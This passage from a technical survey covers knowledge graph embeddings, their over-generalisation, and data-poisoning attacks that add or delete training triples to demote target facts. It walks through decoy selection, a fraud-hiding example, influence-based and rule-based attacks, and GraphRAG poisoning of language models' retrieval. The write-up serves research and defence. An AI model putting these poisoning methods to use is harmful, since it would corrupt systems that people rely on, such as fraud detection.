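PogRE has the lowest ratio throughout, but the differences between models don't follow the theory closely. In both RotatE and PairRE, one exact instance fixes a composition, yet their ratios differ by 0.117 on the rarest patterns. PogRE's ratio is only 0.037 lower than CompoundE's. The ratio also depends on how large a model's distances are. For example, adding 10 to every distance turns mean distances of 2 and 4 into 12 and 14, which raises the ratio from 0.5 to 0.86 without changing any ranking.

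A second test compares rankings on the test facts that have at least one rival answer supported by a pattern's rule body in the training set. For instance, if a film's writer acted in an unrelated film, a model that over-generalises should rank that film above the real prequel. On these facts, PogRE had a higher MRR than TransE, RotatE, PairRE and CompoundE on all three datasets, however rare the patterns were. But PogRE also leads on the full test sets, so this result alone doesn't show that reduced over-generalisation is the reason. A wider lead on the affected facts than on the others would be better evidence.

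The next table gives the overall MRR, including for versions of PogRE with one part removed. HAKE is the best earlier embedding in the comparison on WN18RR and YAGO3-10, and DualE is the best on FB15k-237.

| Model | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PogRE | 0.506 | 0.369 | 0.556 |
| Without the reflections **Qᵣ** | 0.501 | 0.364 | 0.540 |
| Without the shared matrix **R** | 0.505 | 0.365 | 0.517 |
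| Without rescaling **R** | 0.505 | 0.360 | 0.523 |
| Without **Lᵣ** (CompoundE) | 0.491 | 0.357 | 0.477 |
| Best earlier embedding | 0.497 | 0.365 | 0.545 |

Removing **Lᵣ** reduces performance the most, which Kim and Kim attribute to over-generalisation. But the version without reflections has the same **L** for every relation and still keeps more than half of the gain over CompoundE on each dataset. On YAGO3-10, PogRE did best with only two reflections per relation and got worse with more. Some of the benefit may come from a more flexible model. Vector length may also matter, since PogRE has 1,500 coordinates and the CompoundE score on FB15k-237 is identical to the one Ge and colleagues published for a model with 600.

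### Frequency is not truth

PogRE's guarantee requires 1,001 independent starting entities on WN18RR and YAGO3-10, and 1,501 on FB15k-237. No composition pattern in WN18RR has more than 100 instances, and fewer than 2% of those in the other two datasets have more than 1,000. Even these patterns may have too few starting entities, because several instances can start from the same one. PogRE therefore offers only partial generalisation for nearly all composition patterns. Kim and Kim reply that the required numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and that lowering them would bring back the original problem.

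The requirement also depends on the length of the vectors, which designers choose based on accuracy and computation. Kim and Kim used vectors with 100 coordinates on a much larger Wikidata graph. A pattern with 300 independent starting entities could become universal in that model but not in the FB15k-237 model, even if it were equally reliable in both graphs.

Kim and Kim checked a sample of symmetry and inversion patterns by hand to see whether frequency is a reasonable guide. They judged 11 of the 13 patterns with more than 1,000 instances to be universal, and none of those with ten or fewer. Frequency is a much weaker guide between these extremes. They judged only 8 of the 28 patterns with 101 to 1,000 instances to be universal, including the symmetry of "spouse" in FB15k-237, which has 342 instances.

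Kim and Kim then tested relations whose patterns were universal but infrequent, or frequent but local. For the universal but infrequent patterns, PogRE's MRR was 0.150 on FB15k-237, against 0.166 for CompoundE, and 0.283 on YAGO3-10, against 0.377 for RotatE. It still led on WN18RR, with 0.686. For the frequent but local patterns, which occurred only in YAGO3-10, its MRR was 0.172, against 0.185 for CompoundE. Kim and Kim therefore say PogRE alleviates over-generalisation but does not fully resolve it, and they propose using the meaning of the relations in future work.

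A count of instances also doesn't measure how often a rule fails. One pattern that Kim and Kim present as universal infers an actor's nationality from the country of a film they appeared in. It has 5,033 instances in FB15k-237, far more than 1,501, but 11,659 chains satisfy its body, so its confidence is 0.43. Some of the conclusions missing from the dataset may be true, but others are false, since British actors, for example, often appear in American films. A rule that held in all of its 20 cases would have a confidence of 1, but PogRE would still treat it as local.

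## How can an attacker use inference patterns to change what a model ranks highly?

An embedding that extends a pattern too readily infers false facts from true ones, and an attacker can exploit this. If a model relies on a rule, adding triples that satisfy the rule's conditions should raise the score of its conclusion, even when that conclusion is false. This is a form of data poisoning, in which an attacker changes a model's training data to change its predictions. *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) is the founding study of attacks that use symmetry, inversion and composition in this way.

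### What the attacker knows and can change

The attacker starts from a target triple, a missing fact that the model ranks highly, and wants to push it down the ranking. Bhardwaj and colleagues make four assumptions:

- The attacker knows the scoring function, the learned vectors and the training graph.
- The attacker can add triples between existing entities, but cannot delete triples or edit the vectors directly.
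- The additions must be close to the target's two entities in the graph.
- The attacker promotes one wrong tail entity and one wrong head entity. Putting either of them into the target gives a false triple, called a decoy triple.

The first assumption is generous to the attacker. In *Adversarial Robustness of Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, a thesis that extends the study, Bhardwaj (2022) defends it with Kerckhoffs' principle, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. An attack with full knowledge then shows the worst case. Memariani, Sharma and colleagues object in *When Confidence Turns Against You* that attackers often cannot get such access in practice. Adding triples is more realistic, because programs extract many graphs from web pages or user contributions, where outsiders can plant false statements.

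The attacker must add triples before the model is trained. A trained embedding computes scores from its stored vectors, so later changes to the graph have no effect until someone retrains the model. This makes good additions hard to find. In FB15k-237, there are about 3.4 million possible additions around each entity of a target triple, and testing even one properly means training a new model. Inference patterns offer a way to choose additions without this search.

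### Promoting a decoy

Ranks are relative, so the attacker can push the target down the ranking by raising a decoy above it. To raise the decoy, the attacker adds the body of a rule whose conclusion is the decoy. Adding the decoy itself to the graph would not help, because filtered ranking removes known answers from the candidates.

Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with fraud detection. A model correctly predicts that Karl, here a bank customer, is affiliated with a mobster called Joe. The attacker adds triples that connect Karl to an innocent person, who then takes Joe's place in the ranking. Bhardwaj works the example out for all three patterns, with (Karl, works with, Joe) as the target and (Karl, works with, Alice) as the decoy:

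| Pattern | Triples added to the graph |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | (Alice, works with, Karl) |
| Inversion | (Alice, has employee, Karl) |
| Composition | (Karl, deposits, clean account) and (clean account, owned by, Alice) |

The attacker then repeats this for the other side, with a decoy that replaces Karl. Symmetry and inversion attacks therefore add two triples per target, and composition attacks add four. The composition attack is the most worrying in this setting because Karl could create both triples by paying into Alice's account.

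A TransE model with one coordinate shows how retraining can change a ranking. Let "deposits" be 2, "owned by" be 3 and "works with" be 5, so that composition holds exactly. Karl is at 0, Joe at 6 and Alice at 9. As answers to (Karl, works with, ?), Joe is at distance 1 and Alice at distance 4. Training on the two new triples pulls the account toward 2 and Alice toward 5. If Alice reaches 5.5, her distance is 0.5 and she outranks Joe, even though his position and the relation vectors have not changed. But every other fact about Alice also pulls on her vector, so the two new triples will move her less if the graph already contains many facts about her.

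### Choosing the relations

A symmetry attack uses the target's own relation. For inversion and composition, the attacker must find which relations the model treats as an inverse or as the steps of a chain. Bhardwaj and colleagues identify these relations from their vectors, using the same algebra that Yang and colleagues used to search for rules. For TransE, the inverse of **r** is the relation whose vector is closest to −**r**, and the best chain is the pair whose sum is closest to **r**. For DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE, they assume that a true triple satisfies **x** ∘ **r** ≈ **y**, so the best chain is the pair whose product is closest to **r**, and an inverse **r′** should satisfy **r** ∘ **r′** ≈ 1 in every coordinate.

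This assumption holds for RotatE but not for the three models Bhardwaj et al. apply it to. In DistMult, for instance, the inverse of **r** is **r** itself, not 1/**r**. They nevertheless exclude RotatE from the attacks, on the grounds that its scoring function is neither purely additive nor purely multiplicative.

The printed rule for finding an inverse can also select the wrong vector. It requires the coordinate-by-coordinate products of the two vectors to add up to 1. Suppose **r** = (2, 1). The vector that satisfies the derivation, (0.5, 1), gives a total of 2, and DistMult's actual inverse, (2, 1), gives 5. The unrelated vector (0, 1) gives exactly 1, so it fits the rule better than either. The mismatch grows with the number of coordinates. With the 200 used in the experiments, a vector that satisfied the derivation perfectly would give a total of 200.

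### Choosing the decoy

Bhardwaj and colleagues try three ways of choosing the decoy entity. The most elaborate is the soft truth score, which measures how far a model's own scores agree with a rule in a particular case. The logistic function first turns each triple's score into a truth value φ between 0 and 1. Fuzzy logic, which extends "and", "or" and "not" to such values, then gives the truth of the implication:

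φ(body ⇒ conclusion) = 1 − φ(body) + φ(body) × φ(conclusion)

For composition, φ(body) is the product of the truth values of the two steps. If the body has a truth value of 0.9 and the conclusion 0.2, the soft truth score is 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Raising the conclusion's truth value to 0.8 raises the score to 0.82. If the body has a truth value of 0.1 and the conclusion 0.2, the score is 0.92, because a rule is not violated when its condition fails.

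The attack picks the decoy with the lowest score, where the model rates the body as likely but the conclusion as unlikely. The reasoning is that if the model uses the pattern to predict the target, adding the body to the graph will make it apply the pattern to the decoy as well. But a low score could also be a sign that the attack will fail. A model that gives the body 0.9 and the conclusion 0.2 is not applying the pattern to this pair of entities, and adding another training triple may not change that.

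In DistMult, the score cannot measure whether a decoy violates symmetry, because a triple and its reverse always have the same truth value a. The formula becomes 1 − a + a², which has a minimum of 0.75 at a = 0.5. The attack therefore selects decoys with truth values near 0.5, which the model rates as about equally likely to be true or false.

The second method ranks all false answers and takes the one just below the target, since a small increase in its score may be enough to move it above the target. The third takes the entity whose vector has the greatest cosine distance from that of the entity it replaces, meaning it points in the most different direction. In DistMult, if the decoy entity's vector were −**t**, where **t** is the correct tail entity's vector, the decoy's score would be the negative of the target's. Any change to the head entity's vector that raised one score would then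 lower the other by the same amount. This may be why the cosine method was the most damaging for DistMult on every dataset.

### Choosing the linking entity

Composition attacks also need an entity to link the two steps, such as the clean account. Trying every pair of decoy and linking entity would be too slow, so the soft truth version first groups the possible linking entities into 50 to 300 clusters. It finds the best decoy for each cluster and keeps the one with the lowest score. Once the decoy is fixed, all composition attacks choose the linking entity that gives the *highest* soft truth score. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that such an entity satisfies the pattern and should therefore raise the decoy's rank.

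The formula does not support this argument. Once the decoy is fixed, φ(conclusion) is fixed too, and the score can rise only if φ(body) falls. Suppose the conclusion has a truth value of 0.2. If both steps through a linking entity have a truth value of 0.9, the score is 1 − 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.35. If both have a value of 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.99. The attack picks the entity with the highest score, so it selects the chain that the model scores as least plausible.

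In one example that Bhardwaj lists for FB15k-237, the attack targets the fact that Mila Kunis's gender is female. The attack's relation search had picked "acted in" followed by "headquarters city" as a chain leading to "gender", though this rule is clearly not a regularity of the graph. To promote "male", the attack added the triples (Mila Kunis, acted in, Autism) and (Autism, headquarters city, Male). The target's rank in ComplEx changed by 614 places, the largest change that this version of the attack caused on the dataset.

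Choosing relations and entities in separate steps makes the attacks faster. For the 3,342 targets selected for DistMult on FB15k-237, trying every decoy entity once requires checking about 48 million combinations, compared with 11 billion for trying every entity with every relation. Choosing all the additions took about 10 seconds for symmetry and 15 minutes for composition with soft truth scores. An earlier poisoning attack by Zhang and colleagues, which scores a random sample of possible additions, took over four minutes.

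### The experiment

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE and TransE on WN18RR and FB15k-237. They trained each model on the original graph and took as targets all test triples that it ranked in the top ten. This gave 1,195 to 1,369 targets per model on WN18RR and 3,342 to 5,359 on FB15k-237. They then chose triples to add for every target, added them all to the graph, retrained the model with the same settings and ranked the targets again.

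A symmetry attack on DistMult adds as many as 2,630 triples to WN18RR, about 3% of the training data. All the additions go into one graph, so those aimed at one target can help or harm the attack on another. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when an attacker adds only two triples to lower the rank of one fact.

The table gives the MRR on the targets. For each pattern, it shows the most damaging of the three ways to choose a decoy. The baselines are random additions next to the target's entities and the better of two earlier poisoning methods, CRIAGE and the one by Zhang and colleagues.

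| Dataset | Model | Before | Random | Earlier attack | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| | ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| | ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| | TransE | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
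| | ComplEx | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| | ConvE | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| | TransE | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Symmetry attacks do the most damage. On WN18RR they lower the MRR by 37% for DistMult and ComplEx, 34% for ConvE and 33% for TransE. On FB15k-237 they lower it by 25% for DistMult and 16% for the other three. These percentages come from the MRR values in the table. The 2021 paper gives 33% for ComplEx on WN18RR, which Bhardwaj corrects to 37%.

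The attacks do not always beat earlier work, although the paper states that they win "in all cases". To two decimals, the symmetry attack ties with the earlier attack for TransE on WN18RR and for ComplEx on FB15k-237. The inversion and composition attacks beat the earlier attack only for ConvE on WN18RR.

Some of the damage on FB15k-237 would occur without the attacks, because the targets are the triples on which the original model did best, partly by luck, and almost any retrained model will do worse on them. Adding random triples across the whole graph reduces DistMult's MRR from 0.61 to 0.54, nearly half of the drop that the symmetry attack causes. On WN18RR, the same control lowers DistMult's MRR by only 0.02, so the large drops there are mostly due to the attacks.

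Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the number of facts around each target, and the examples in the thesis fit this explanation. When decoys were chosen by soft truth score, the target that moved furthest in WN18RR, by more than 13,000 places, was the statement that one sense of "date" is a kind of month. It has 11 neighbouring triples, while the target that moved least has 146. In FB15k-237, the target that moved furthest, by 1,292 places, was the statement that Oprah Winfrey is on the Time 100 list. It has 76 neighbouring triples.

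### How far do the targets fall?

A large drop in MRR can come from small movements near the top of the ranking. The Hits@1 figures help to show how far the targets moved. Among queries whose correct answer does not come first, the average reciprocal rank is:

(MRR − Hits@1) / (1 − Hits@1)

The symmetry attack on ComplEx in WN18RR lowers Hits@1 from 0.84 to 0.24. MRR after the attack is 0.56, so the 76% of queries whose correct answer is not ranked first have an average reciprocal rank of (0.56 − 0.24)/0.76 = 0.42. Second place counts as 0.5 and third as 0.33, so about half or more of these answers must be in second place. For ConvE the average is 0.46, which puts about three quarters of them in second place. We would expect this pattern if a single decoy had overtaken each target.

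The attack by Zhang and colleagues displaces fewer targets but seems to push them much further down the ranking. It leaves ComplEx with a Hits@1 of 0.74 and an MRR of 0.76, so the answers not ranked first have an average reciprocal rank of about 0.08, equivalent to 13th place.

In the fraud example, this difference matters more than the MRR. An investigator who looks only at the top answer would see Alice and miss Joe, but one who checks the top ten would probably still find Joe in second place. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not report Hits@10, so their results don't show how well the attacks would hide a fact from someone who checks the top ten.

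### Inversion attacks need inverse relations

The weak results for inversion have a simple explanation, which is that WN18RR and FB15k-237 exclude inverse relations. A model trained on them has no inversion to learn, and the attacker has no inverse to find. On WN18RR, for instance, the attack picked "derivationally related form", a symmetric relation, as the inverse of "hypernym". Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on WN18, which still has its inverse relations:

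| Model | Before | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| ComplEx | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| ConvE | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| TransE | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

For ComplEx on WN18, inversion is the most damaging pattern. The most effective version uses the false answer ranked just below the target as its decoy, and it lowers Hits@1 from 0.99 to 0.68. The answers that are no longer first have an average reciprocal rank of 0.16/0.32 = 0.5, so nearly all of them are now second. On WN18RR, the same version leaves an average of 0.25, with no sign that many decoys take first place. The attacker deletes nothing, so the WN18 graph still contains the original evidence for the targets, but adding the same kind of evidence for the decoy puts it ahead of the target in about a third of cases.

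DistMult's results on WN18 suggest that the faulty selection rule caused the inversion attacks to use the wrong relations. Because DistMult learns nearly the same vector for a relation and its inverse, adding a triple with the true inverse should do about as much damage as adding one with the target's own relation. But symmetry attacks reduced the MRR to 0.50, while inversion attacks reduced it only to 0.79.

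### Attacks that improve TransE

On WN18RR, composition attacks on TransE raised the targets' MRR from 0.36 to at least 0.53 instead of lowering it. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the decoys' ranks had improved too. They suggest that WN18RR contains no compositions and TransE is sensitive to them, so adding them improved the model's predictions for all triples, including the targets. The effect was smaller on FB15k-237, which does contain compositions. There, the MRR was 0.63 before the attack and 0.63 to 0.69 after it.

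One of their own results counts against this explanation, because it shows that the improvement in TransE was not specific to composition. The symmetry attack with soft truth scores adds no chains, yet it raised TransE's MRR on WN18RR to 0.57, as high as any composition attack did. On WN18, the same attack raised TransE's MRR from 0.65 to 0.74, while the composition attack with soft truth scores lowered it to 0.53.

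There may be another cause, judging by the Hits@1 figures. TransE ranked the correct answer first for only 3% of the targets before the attack, and for 27% to 36% afterwards. Its main weakness on symmetric relations is that the entity in the query tends to outrank the correct answer. Adding thousands of triples may have shifted the vectors enough to stop this happening for some relations. Comparing the entities that ranked first before and after the attack would show whether it did.

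### Does a successful attack prove that a model relies on the pattern?

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose the attacks as a way to understand models as well as to test their security. If a model is sensitive to a pattern, an attack that uses the pattern should work, and they conclude from the symmetry results that all four models are sensitive to symmetry. In theory, if attacks using one pattern succeed more than attacks using another, this indicates which pattern the model relies on. But they caution in their discussion of the work's broader impact that such claims are hard to make in practice, because nobody had properly measured which patterns the benchmarks contain.

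Other reasons for doubt depend on the model. DistMult gives (Alice, works with, Karl) and (Karl, works with, Alice) the same score whatever it has learned. Adding the first triple is therefore equivalent to adding the second, which is the decoy, except that filtered ranking doesn't remove the decoy. The attack works just as well on relations that are not symmetric. It exposes a real weakness, but the weakness follows from the scoring formula and can be proved without an experiment.

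For ComplEx, the additions often used relations that are not symmetric either. To hide the fact about the date and the month, the attack added a "hypernym" triple stating that the month is a kind of week. This was meant to support the reverse, the false conclusion that a week is a kind of month. Bhardwaj notes that "hypernym" isn't symmetric and attributes the attack's success to the graph structure around the two entities, which had no direct or two-step link between them. ComplEx can represent "hypernym" as a one-way relation, so a model that had fully learned this should have treated the addition as evidence against the false conclusion.

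Bhardwaj and colleagues describe ConvE's scoring function as symmetric, although no relation vector makes it so. The symmetry may come from their training method. They trained without reciprocal relations, alternating between batches that pair a relation with a head entity and batches that pair it with a tail entity. If ConvE's network processes both kinds of pair in the same way, then training on (Alice, works with, Karl) with the head hidden teaches it to predict Alice from Karl and "works with", which is also the input for the query (Karl, works with, ?).

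If TransE fits the added triple exactly, the decoy is left at a distance of 2‖**r**‖, which is small only if **r** is close to zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead attribute the attack's success to the new triple's effect on Karl's vector, which changes the target's score. This explanation does not involve symmetry, because any triple about Karl changes his vector. On WN18RR, the symmetry attack did no better against TransE than the earlier attack did.

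Bhardwaj suggests that some of the pattern attacks' advantage may instead come from using decoys, whatever the pattern. The thesis also tests attacks that find the training triple with the most influence on a target and add a version of it with one entity replaced. Against ComplEx on WN18RR, the best of these lowers the MRR from 0.89 to 0.75, while the symmetry attack lowers it to 0.56. But the influence-based attacks are designed to lower the target's score, whereas the pattern attacks are designed to worsen its rank by promoting a rival triple, the decoy, and the evaluation measures rank.

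Researchers also use poisoning to explain individual predictions. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) includes an earlier poisoning method among the techniques for finding the triples behind a prediction. Deleting a triple can show that a prediction depended on it, but adding one is weaker evidence of how the model made its original prediction, because it shows only that the model can learn something new from the added triple. In *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2022) use symbolic methods to choose their changes and conclude that these methods can partly explain what embeddings predict.

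A better control would keep the entities and change only the relation. If (Alice, has employee, Karl) lowers Joe's rank no more than a triple that links Alice to Karl by an unrelated relation, inversion is not the cause. The study's random additions don't provide this comparison, because they change the entities too. The closest evidence is from ComplEx on WN18 and WN18RR, where the same attack promotes decoys to first place far more often if the graph contains inverse relations. Generated graphs with known rules would allow a cleaner test, and Bhardwaj and colleagues call for such datasets. Later attacks have mostly kept to the familiar benchmarks. *LLMAtKGE* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses the same four models and two datasets, but attacks only test triples that all four models rank first and changes a single triple for each.

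## Which other attacks exploit learned regularities, and what protects against them?

The attacks on symmetry, inversion and composition add triples that fit a pattern the attacker chose in advance. Other attacks start from a prediction and look for the training triples that support it, whatever the pattern. The attacker then deletes the most important of these triples or adds one that counteracts it. Retraining the model for every candidate would take too long, so each method has to estimate which triples matter.

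### Estimating how a vector will move

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, attack a target triple by moving the vector of one of its entities. They don't try to move the relation's vector, because far more facts hold it in place. The attack first finds the direction in which a small move lowers the target's score fastest. It then rates every training triple that has this entity in the same position:

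benefit of deletion = f(before the move) − λ f(after the move)

Here f is the triple's score and λ is a weight. Suppose the entity is at 0 in a one-coordinate TransE model and the attacker wants it at −1. If the move increases a triple's distance from 0 to 1, the triple's benefit with λ = 1 is 0 − (−1) = 1. This triple holds the entity in place, so the attacker deletes it. For additions, the attacker looks for triples that fit better after the move than before.

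The attacker needs the scoring function and the learned vectors. On WN18, deleting one triple for each of 100 test facts lowered TransE's MRR on those facts from 0.39 to 0.11. On FB15k, where entities have more facts, deleting four triples per test fact lowered the MRR only from 0.26 to 0.19.

Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, estimate the retrained score itself. Their method, CRIAGE, considers triples that share the target's tail entity and assumes that retraining changes only that entity's vector **t**. Let **z** be the vector that the model computes from the target's head entity and relation, so that the target scores **z** · **t**. Let **z′** be the same for the added triple, and φ the probability that the model gives this triple. Adding it moves **t** by approximately:

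Δ**t** = (1 − φ)(**H** + φ(1 − φ)**z′z′**ᵀ)⁻¹ **z′**

The target's score changes by **z** · Δ**t**. The matrix **H** contains the second derivatives of the training loss and measures how strongly the existing facts constrain **t**. On two small graphs, CRIAGE's ranking of candidate triples correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 with the ranking from retraining.

Adding one fact per target lowered DistMult's Hits@1 on YAGO3-10 from 37% to 26.9%. On 100 facts that the model had ranked first by the narrowest margins, Hits@1 fell from 100% to 49.3%. Raising the score of the best false answer always reduced Hits@1 more than lowering the score of the true one, which agrees with the success of decoys. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that the scores of false facts are easier to change because the graph contains no evidence for them.

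They also looked for rules among the most influential triples. For both DistMult and ConvE, a common one was that a child of someone's spouse is also that person's child. Neither model has relation parameters that guarantee composition, so a prediction can depend on a triple in a rule body even when the parameters don't encode the rule.

### Comparing the target with training triples

Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, borrow three techniques for tracing a prediction back to its training examples:

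- **Instance similarity** compares the vectors that a model computes for two triples just before it reduces them to scores. In DistMult, such a vector lists the products for each coordinate.
- **Gradient similarity** compares the changes that two triples would make to the model's parameters during training.
- **Influence functions** estimate how removing a triple would change all the parameters, and through them the target's score.

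All three need the learned vectors, and the last two also need the loss function. The attacker may make one change per target. To add a triple, the attack takes the most influential triple and replaces one of its entities with the most dissimilar entity.

On WN18RR, the most damaging deletions lowered the MRR from 1.00 to 0.25 for DistMult, 0.28 for ComplEx and 0.17 for ConvE. Instance similarity did as well as influence functions on DistMult and ComplEx, with much less computation. On ConvE, instance similarity left the MRR at 0.84 or higher, while influence functions lowered it to 0.22.

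Betz and colleagues found that this evaluation stopped filtering out the deleted triples and the non-target test facts after the attack, so correct answers could count as errors. In one comparison, this change lowered the MRR from 1.0 to 0.756 without any attack, and the attack then lowered it to 0.619. They repeated the experiments with consistent filtering, averaged five runs and added a baseline that retrains the model on unchanged data.

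### An attack that needs only the graph

Betz and colleagues' own attack uses no information about the model. The program AnyBURL mines rules from the training data for 100 seconds. For each target, the attack takes the most confident rule that predicts it and deletes a triple from the rule body, choosing at random if there are two. In one WN18RR target, "breakable" is a related form of "break". The symmetry rule for this relation has a confidence of 0.92, so the attack deletes the reversed triple. To add a triple instead, the attack takes the one it would have deleted and replaces one of its entities with a random entity.

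The table gives the MRR on targets that the original model ranked first. The attribution column shows the most damaging of the six variants in each case.

| Dataset and change | Model | Retraining only | Random change | Embedding shift | Best attribution | Mined rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, deletion | ComplEx | 0.981 | 0.890 | 0.958 | 0.272 | 0.278 |
| | DistMult | 0.992 | 0.916 | 0.974 | 0.237 | 0.244 |
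| | ConvE | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.789 | 0.174 | 0.175 |
| WN18RR, addition | ComplEx | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.974 | 0.887 | 0.874 |
| | DistMult | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.890 | 0.876 |
| | ConvE | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.927 | 0.878 |
| FB15k-237, deletion | ComplEx | 0.853 | 0.873 | 0.822 | 0.814 | 0.817 |
| | DistMult | 0.865 | 0.869 | 0.833 | 0.817 | 0.822 |
| | ConvE | 0.821 | 0.818 | 0.806 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
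| FB15k-237, addition | ComplEx | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.845 | 0.856 |
| | DistMult | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.853 | 0.828 | 0.843 |
| | ConvE | 0.820 | 0.788 | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.799 |

On WN18RR, deleting a triple chosen using mined rules does about as much damage as deleting one chosen with full access to the model. Deleting a random neighbouring triple leaves the MRR near 0.9, so the damage comes from losing the specific triple the rule identifies. This is good evidence that the rules and the embeddings depend on the same facts.

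However, most of that evidence concerns one pattern, symmetry. The targets had to rank first in both directions, which favors facts whose reverse is in the training set, and Betz and colleagues report that symmetry explains many of them. The attack also doesn't show that the relation parameters encode symmetry. ConvE's MRR falls the most, even though it has no parameters that guarantee symmetry. DistMult always gives a triple and its reverse the same score, so deleting the reverse in effect removes a training example of the target.

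On FB15k-237, retraining alone lowers the MRR by 0.13 to 0.18, and the rule-based attack lowers it by at most 0.05 more. The models may still use the rules, because deleting one triple can leave plenty of other evidence for the target. One target, the Japanese nationality of the voice actor Miyuki Sawashiro, follows from her birth in Tokyo with a confidence of 0.76, but the graph also records that she lives in Tokyo and is a Japanese voice actor.

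Some of the rules also apply only to particular entities, such as the rule that a nutrient in milk is also in cheese. An embedding could make the same prediction by giving milk and cheese similar vectors, without any pattern in its relation parameters. Because the attack covers only correct predictions, it doesn't test whether the rules would also predict the false facts that a model ranks highly.

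Li and colleagues replaced the rule miner with a language model that selects from a list of candidate triples and generates an explanation. On WN18RR, deleting the selected triples lowered the MRR to 0.21 for DistMult, 0.21 for ComplEx and 0.14 for ConvE, compared with 0.29, 0.31 and 0.22 for deletions based on mined rules. In their worked example, the language model also selected the reverse of the target. Its explanations are easier to read than a rule, but they give reasons for selecting a triple and don't describe how the embedding made its prediction.

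### Why deletions usually do more damage

On WN18RR, a single deletion lowers the MRR to below 0.3, while a single addition leaves it at 0.87 or higher. A deletion can remove the only evidence for a fact, which an addition leaves in place. Most additions in these studies only shift the embeddings of the target's entities, without supporting a rival answer. The symmetry attack with decoys does support a rival, and its two additions per target did much more damage on WN18RR.

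Deleting a triple is harder, though, because an attacker usually needs permission to edit either the graph or every source that states the fact.

### Attacks without a target

All the attacks so far are targeted, meaning the attacker knows which predictions to spoil. An untargeted attack tries to lower a model's accuracy on facts the attacker hasn't seen. *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses mined rules to do this without access to the model or the test facts.

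The deletion attack removes triples that are conclusions of the most confident rules, so that these rules lose their instances. The addition attack starts from low-confidence rules and replaces one relation in each rule body with another that often occurs with the same entities. It then adds conclusions of the resulting false rules. One such rule might be that people were born in the country where they studied.

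The table shows Hits@10 on WN18RR, in per cent, after changes equal to 10% of the training data, or about 8,700 triples. CompGCN is a graph neural network, and RNNLogic and NCRL are rule learners.

| Model | Before | Random deletion | Rule-based deletion | Random addition | Rule-based addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 49.9 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 47.1 | 43.2 |
| DistMult | 52.9 | 48.3 | 44.9 | 51.6 | 47.7 |
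| ComplEx | 55.8 | 51.2 | 47.4 | 54.5 | 52.4 |
| CompGCN | 53.8 | 48.4 | 44.3 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| RNNLogic | 52.5 | 46.6 | 36.3 | 50.0 | 42.7 |
| NCRL | 60.9 | 63.1 | 61.1 | 53.0 | 43.7 |

For the three embedding models, random deletions cause more than half the drop that rule-based deletions do. The additions do more harm at the top of the ranking than Hits@10 shows. DistMult's MRR falls from 0.393 to 0.244, although most of its correct answers stay in the top ten. The rule learner RNNLogic loses more than any embedding model under both attacks, as expected if embeddings depend less directly on rules. NCRL is a special case, because Zhao and colleagues also used it to choose the changes.

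### Shared training and graphs for language models

Li and colleagues mention a poisoning attack by Zhou and colleagues on federated embeddings, which several organisations train together without pooling their graphs. Either the central server or a participant can carry out the attack.

A larger body of recent work concerns GraphRAG, a technique that turns documents into a knowledge graph from which a language model retrieves information before answering. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) reports that the graph weakens older text-poisoning attacks but lets a planted text affect several questions at once. *KEPo* (2026) links planted facts into one large cluster, because retrieval gives more weight to larger clusters. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), a targeted attack succeeded more than 93% of the time, and an untargeted one cut answer accuracy from 95% to 50% by changing less than 0.05%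 of the text.

These attacks support the addition attacks' assumption that outsiders can change a graph by editing its source text. They work through retrieval, though, so they are not evidence about patterns in relation vectors.

### Screening suspicious triples

The most direct defence is to remove planted triples before training. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested a screen based on CRIAGE, which assumes that a false triple has little influence on the model's predictions for the facts around it. They planted one random false triple next to each of 100 training facts, retrained DistMult and flagged the neighbour with the least influence. This found the false triple in 55% of cases when it had the same relation as the training fact, and in 42% when its relation was also random. Choosing a neighbour at random found it in 19.7% of cases.

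In practice a screen would do worse, because it couldn't rely on every neighbourhood containing exactly one error. Even in this test, where it could, about half of the flagged triples were true. A true fact that is unrelated to its neighbours also has little influence, so the screen would tend to delete facts that the model cannot recover from the rest of the graph.

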